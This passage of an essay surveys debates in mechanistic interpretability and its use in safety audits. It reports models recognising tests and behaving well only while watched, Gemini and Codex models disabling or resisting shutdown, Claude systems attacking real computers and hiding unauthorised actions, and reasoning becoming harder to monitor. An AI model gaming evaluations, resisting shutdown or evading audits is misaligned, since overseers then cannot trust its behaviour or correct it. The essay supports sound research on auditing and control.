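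Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations related to being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

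The 8% is hard to interpret, though. The direction might also carry ideas related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the behaviour it was meant to reveal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. They also report that several other directions stopped the model from talking about tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours in question. The measured rate therefore depends on the choice of direction, and no theory identifies which direction would show how the model behaves when it really believes nobody is testing it.

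In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. While working through maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain this behaviour in every model.

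The simplest proxy task in this approach is to use a hypothesis to predict what an intervention will do. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful ones. This is the second of the four kinds of prediction from the first section, made for one hypothesis at a time. The team also wants researchers to state results in terms of behaviour. Showing that a direction built from prompts about testing increases blackmail is better evidence than showing that an SAE direction has an effect and seems, from its examples, to be about testing.

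One commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that their uses are almost impossible to foresee. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. The team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to work that way. But it thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and recommends stopping after about two weeks to ask whether an idea is making progress.

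The study of modular addition provides evidence for both sides. It used a tiny network on an artificial task, a kind of project that the DeepMind team now holds to a higher standard because the results may not carry over to large models. It also led to some of the field's few derivations of what a network will learn. Nine months after the first of those derivations, nobody could have named a safety problem it had solved, and the audit of Sonnet 4.5 two years on used none of them.

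A 2026 blog post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, raises a different worry. Interpretability methods take extra effort, and when researchers judge them by performance on a task, they compete with simpler methods that ignore a model's internals. Researchers then keep whatever work beats the simpler methods, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The DeepMind team answers that a task can itself test understanding. In one such test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. But the investigators had a dataset that included some of the obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Those solutions could succeed without much understanding, as the critic feared.

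### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind team within a week with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. First, Gao argues that when several explanations fit the same behaviour, knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, just as it helps programmers to watch a program's internal state instead of guessing from its output. Second, Gao bets that an account of the whole circuit will generalise better. Future models will differ from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of telling when it will stop working.

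Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits are getting simpler and more faithful to the network. Some of these circuits come from models that his own team trains with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each part has few connections. The DeepMind team sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to replace the leading ones. It also thinks full explanation is getting harder, because models now work in many steps and use outside tools. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since the DeepMind team accepts ambitious work as one bet among several. But it wants to judge that work by what people can do with it, while Gao values the understanding partly for models that don't exist yet, where nobody can test its usefulness.

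Few experiments have directly tested the bet on generalisation. The SAE experiment tested a related idea, that a detector with understandable parts would work better on unfamiliar prompts, but it did not. This is weak evidence about circuits, because a sparse probe only reads a few directions and doesn't describe what the network does with them. The Pizza formula gives Gao's view a little support, since it correctly implies where Zhong and colleagues' network fails when only one circle is left. A fair test on a language model would take a circuit and a probe that predict the model's behaviour equally well on familiar prompts, then compare their predictions on a new kind of prompt.

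### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had done more than any other company to pursue full decomposition, but Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's first reasons concern urgency. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the company needs to find out why. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such problems, but this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

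These reasons would hold even if full decomposition were going well, so the change is weaker evidence against the ambitious goal than DeepMind's change, which came partly from disappointment with the results. Anthropic's team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

One of the field's newer tools shows how far researchers can get without a theory of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written description, and another copy to turn the description back into the activation. Both copies get a higher reward the closer the result is to the original. The procedure doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative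 during training in all three Claude models tested. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The critic of pragmatic research objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the first copy may describe thoughts the model never had. A high reward doesn't rule this out, because the two copies could in principle come to use a phrase in a sense that human readers don't know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, and for now the descriptions are best treated as leads that need such checks. A theory of how activations carry meaning might make some of that checking unnecessary.

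### Are networks too complex to explain?

In April 2025, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he hoped for a precise "MRI" that would reveal the inner workings of an AI model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott answered him a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

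Their sharpest argument compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, they suggest, we could probably replace the model with something far smaller. A summary also has to leave things out, starting with the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

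They support this with examples of methods that disappointed. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this record with cases in which interpretability led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. Such cases show that the research has been useful, but they don't address the argument about size.

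That argument is right about explanations of whole networks. Once we know that a network adds modulo 113, we can discard it and do the addition ourselves. The argument is weaker for an explanation of one part. ARC could describe in a couple of sentences how two neurons keep a running maximum, but the rest of that network remained obscure, and the description didn't make the network unnecessary. The DeepMind team similarly suspects that networks have some clear structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It sees little progress on the tail and is content to use the clear part, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott think that a method that misses the tail misses the cases that matter most for safety.

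Their alternative is to work from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthening or weakening them. The intervention on Sonnet 4.5 did this too, so in practice their approach has become close to that of the pragmatic researchers. But the comparison with meteorology also weakens their case. Forecasters can ignore molecules because they have equations for pressure, temperature and wind, and nobody has such equations for honesty in a language model. A higher-level theory would be shorter, if someone found it, but researchers in learning mechanics have so far found such laws only for quantities like the loss.

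Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if what they call the principle of explanatory optimism is true. This is the conjecture that humans can understand at least the important parts of what networks learn. It claims more than that an explanation exists, since a correct explanation could still be too hard for any human to understand. ARC doesn't need this conjecture because an algorithm would read its explanations.

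The waves in addition networks are encouraging for optimists. Nobody expected the network to use them, but people understood them easily afterwards. However, such successes are a biased sample, because researchers choose networks they hope to explain and tend to publish when they succeed. ARC's failure to understand the eleven neurons is weak evidence against the optimists, since someone may understand them next year. To make the conjecture testable, its supporters would have to choose the networks in advance and say how much of each network's performance people should be able to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a start on this, but its networks are far smaller than any in practical use.

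### A paradigm in crisis, or none at all?

People often excuse the lack of theory by saying that the field is young, or "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution, and a field is pre-paradigmatic until its researchers agree on one. Once they agree, they do normal science, which means using the paradigm to solve puzzles. Results that the paradigm can't account for are called anomalies. When enough of them accumulate, researchers start to question the basic assumptions, and the field enters a crisis. A paradigm shift happens when most researchers move to a new framework that handles the anomalies better.

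Lee Sharkey, who led the review of open problems, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field inherited a complete paradigm from computational neuroscience. That paradigm included both the field's methods and the idea that networks represent things in patterns spread across many neurons. In 1959, neuroscientists were describing neurons by the images that excited them most. Others learned what brain regions do by cooling or burning them, much as researchers now ablate attention heads.

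Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two waves. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and showed that image classifiers contain structure people can interpret, but researchers struggled to explain polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition, followed by SAEs, and has its own anomalies: nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger SAEs split features into smaller ones with no obvious stopping point, and the theory doesn't explain how features are arranged relative to one another. Sharkey dates the crisis to 2025 and thinks DeepMind's results on harmful prompts, coming after these anomalies, set it off.

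Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is to split up a network's weights instead of its activations. The basic unit is then a mechanism, which is a component of the weights, and a feature is any property of the input that activates a mechanism. Unlike an SAE, this method limits how finely researchers can split a network, because the components must add up to the original weights. Sharkey stressed that these advantages were still only theoretical in 2025. Linsefors has since used a later version of the method as evidence about superposition.

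The dispute over neurons fits Kuhn's description of a crisis well. Cammarata rejects the explanation of polysemanticity that launched the second wave and calls for "rapid normal science on the network itself", starting from its neurons. Sharkey also proposes returning to the network itself but treats neurons as no more basic than SAE features. Both blame the second wave's unit of explanation, but they disagree about what should replace it.

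Other researchers think the field has no paradigm good enough to build on. A good one should have strong evidence behind it, apply widely and make further work possible. The exact algebra of transformers, in which every layer adds its output to the residual stream, meets all three criteria but is too low-level. Using it to find out whether a model has goals is like using chemistry to find out whether an animal has them. The idea that models represent features linearly is closer to the right level, but researchers mostly invoke it after finding something linear.

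The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Sharkey considers it unfortunate that the field inherited ideas from neuroscience, which has made limited progress with them. In a well-known exercise, neuroscientists' methods revealed very little about a microprocessor, a device that engineers understand completely. Sharkey also accepts that the field looks pre-paradigmatic when viewed as a branch of machine learning. A paradigm in Kuhn's sense need not include a predictive theory, since researchers can share methods and standards for decades without principles that let them derive their results.

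Researchers can also improve their standards before they have a theory. Brain imaging researchers had to confront their own problems with reliability when different groups reached different results from the same data and the same question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using statistics to test each finding against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. That would make individual findings more reliable whichever paradigm the field adopts.

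### When partial understanding is enough

Practical success without theory is most convincing when a method finds something people can check. The audits of Claude are one example, and Shone and Dunlap's study of "unlearning" is another. Developers use unlearning methods to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and judge them by whether the model then fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap looked at the neurons of models that had unlearned material on cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and developers can act on that finding without a general theory.

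Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda said he did not think researchers could realistically understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarized the alternative as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safety methods to fill the gaps.

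How reassuring that is depends on whether the tool always misses the same concepts. Suppose an auditor checks three times for a concept related to deception. If each check independently has an 81% chance of finding it (90% of 90%), the auditor will miss it all three times in only 0.7% of cases. But if the tool can never detect a tenth of the concepts because of how it works, the chance of missing this one is just over 10%. Repeating the check can't bring that below 10%, and other methods help only if they can detect concepts this tool can't. To tell which case applies, auditors need to know what the tool can't detect and why, which a list of its past successes doesn't show.

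Future models raise a similar difficulty. testingthewaters recalls that one of the field's founding papers, from 2021, expressed the hope that interpretability might help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models not yet built. The pragmatic researchers' best substitute is to keep testing methods on the newest model available. They consider Sonnet 4.5 one of the best stand-ins, though an imperfect one, for later models that recognise tests. This works as long as researchers can tell when a method stops working. If a later model recognised tests in a way that subtracting the direction didn't affect, the audit would again show a misbehaviour rate near 0%, as it would for a safe model.
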